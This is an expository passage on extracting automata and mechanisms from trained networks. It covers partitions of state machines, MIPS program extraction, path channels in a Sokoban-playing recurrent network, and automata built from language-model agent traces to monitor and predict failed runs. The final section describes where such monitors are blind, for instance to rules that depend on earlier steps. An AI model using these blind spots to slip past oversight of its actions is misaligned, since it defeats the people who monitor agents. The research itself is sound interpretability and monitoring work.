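States with the same carry have identical rows in the transition table, so merging them forces no other mergers. Merging any two states with different carries forces all four states to merge. The partition by carry is therefore closed, but the partition by output bit is not. The carry updates independently of the output bit, and the next output bit depends on the current carry, so the two bits form a chain.

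The machine also splits in parallel. Merging only 00 with 10 gives one closed partition, merging only 01 with 11 gives another, and their product is zero. But each part has three states, compared with four in the whole machine, and both parts have to track the carry. This is the same wasteful kind of split found earlier in the machine that stores its last two symbols.

MIPS does not test whether the automaton splits into independent parts. It chooses the code that makes the program short, and a short program does not necessarily have variables that update separately. A hidden state that consists of two bits may therefore not have two independent parts, though it would be easy to assume so from the bits alone.

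The choice of coordinates can also create loops among the variables of an extracted program. Michaud and colleagues compared the programs that MIPS produced with and without the simplification step for the task of adding up the last five numbers. Without it, the program has five variables that depend on one another in loops, with constants such as 190 and 480 in the formulas. With it, the variables form a one-way chain in which the first stores the newest number and each of the others copies the one before it. The output is their sum.

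Part of the simplification tries to split the hidden state into independent parts. If the network's update is linear, h' = Wh + Vx + b, MIPS looks for coordinates in which W is diagonal, as in a diagonal state-space model. Some matrices can't be made diagonal, such as the one for a memory of the last five numbers, where the closest available form is a chain. For non-linear networks, MIPS computes W as though the non-linear functions were absent, so coordinates that look separate may still interact.

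### A planner with too many states to list

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so a good player has to plan. A recurrent design from 2019 learned to play well without built-in search, and researchers have since tried to find out how such networks plan.

The first evidence came from behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed that an agent of this type solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps first. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that such a network sometimes paces in a circle before it acts, and suggested that this gives it time to develop a plan. The board is the same after the circle as before it, so if the network then acts differently, the difference must come from its hidden state.

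An automaton of the kind Koul and colleagues extracted would need a state for each plan. The hidden state of the most closely studied network has 9,600 numbers, arranged in 96 channels that each cover the board with a 10 × 10 grid. Even a crude summary that assigns one of four directions, or none, to each of the 64 playable squares has 5^64 possible values, or about 5 × 10^44. Only a small fraction of these would be sensible plans, but there would still be too many for anyone to read.

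Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, described the network by its mechanisms instead. They inspected every channel and found 59 that store planned moves. A high value at some square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. Plans develop as follows:

- The network marks the first moves next to the boxes and the last moves next to the targets.
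- Small sets of weights, which are the same at every square, extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Going straight has larger weights than turning.
- Walls produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase it, so that another route can take over.
- Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

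Taufeeque and colleagues supported this account with interventions. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41%. Editing the box and agent channels to make the agent take a different action worked 88% of the time. In one level with two equally good routes, removing the weights between the "down" and "right" channels left both plans active at once.

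The network was trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. A table of states and transitions for the small board would have given no indication that this was possible.

A state list is useful when each state has a distinct role, as in the four-state machine that detects 000. For Sokoban, nearly all the entries would repeat the fact that a path continues to the next square, once for every arrangement of the rest of the board, while the weights encode that fact only once. The list therefore stops being useful well before it becomes impossible to write down.

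In the Sokoban mechanisms, neighbouring squares influence each other in both directions, and so do competing moves at one square, so the mechanisms form neither a parallel split nor a one-way chain. Partition pairs could describe this wiring, since they record what information each part needs about the others. Some splits may also exist only in certain levels. For instance, the plans for two boxes in separate rooms might hardly affect each other, but a closed partition has to hold for every state and input.

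Taufeeque and colleagues' account is incomplete because they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They studied one network in detail, though they found the main mechanisms in four others. The account's fidelity also cannot be measured as an automaton's can, because a list of mechanisms does not predict an action for every board.

### Automata from the records of language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built automata from records of such steps in 12 public datasets, without access to the models' internal vectors.

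Cho and colleagues first reduce each message or tool call to a symbol for its type, such as "search" or "edit". They then build a prefix tree of all the recorded runs, as in state merging. They merge all states reached by the same last action, whereas Merrill and Tsilivis merged states with similar hidden vectors. Finally, they drop most transitions that occur only once. Because of how states are merged, a dataset with 42 types of action always gives 43 states, one per type and one for the start. The 12 machines have between 7 and 43 states, but this number reflects how many types of action the researchers distinguish, not how complicated the agent is.

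On average, the machines could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in held-out runs, and they rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose steps had been shuffled. Uncertainty about the next action averaged 2.44 bits across five datasets when a predictor used only how common each action was, and 0.93 bits when it used the machine's state. As Cho and colleagues point out, predicting from the state is in effect a bigram model, which predicts each action from the one before it. The best method that also used earlier actions reached 0.73 bits, so those actions carry some information that the machine discards.

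Cho and colleagues also used the machines to predict which runs would fail. They combined how surprising each run's transitions were with other measurements for each state, such as message length and error rate. The chance that a failed run got a higher risk score than a successful one was 0.94 on the dataset where this worked best and 0.80 on SWE-agent, a set of software-repair runs. Guessing would give 0.5. Whether the machine could follow a run at all predicted failure no better than guessing.

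Predicting failure during a run was harder. About a third of the way through SWE-agent runs, a simple monitor flagged failing ones with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms) of 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84% of the runs fail. A quarter of the way through, the ranking of runs by risk was right 66% of the time, which is better than chance but weak grounds for stopping an agent.

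One machine built from the runs of four language models could follow all four perfectly on a set of customer-service tasks, but this is close to guaranteed because the machine contains nearly every transition that any of them made. A more informative result is that machines built separately for each model shared 80% to 92% of their main transitions. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and instructions shape the sequence of actions more than the model does, at least on these tasks.

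Such a machine can summarise what agents usually do next and flag a step that no earlier run contained. It cannot check a rule that depends on anything before the last action. Suppose an agent must verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund, and it looks up the order in between. After the lookup, the machine is in the same state whether or not the agent verified the customer. Unlike L*, the method cannot query sequences that no one has recorded.

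It also cannot reveal independent parts. Like the Pong machine, it is a reset machine, so every partition is closed wherever transitions exist. The smallest machine, with seven states, has 877 partitions, all of them closed. The machine would be the same whether the agent kept separate records of the customer's identity and the state of the order or mixed them together.
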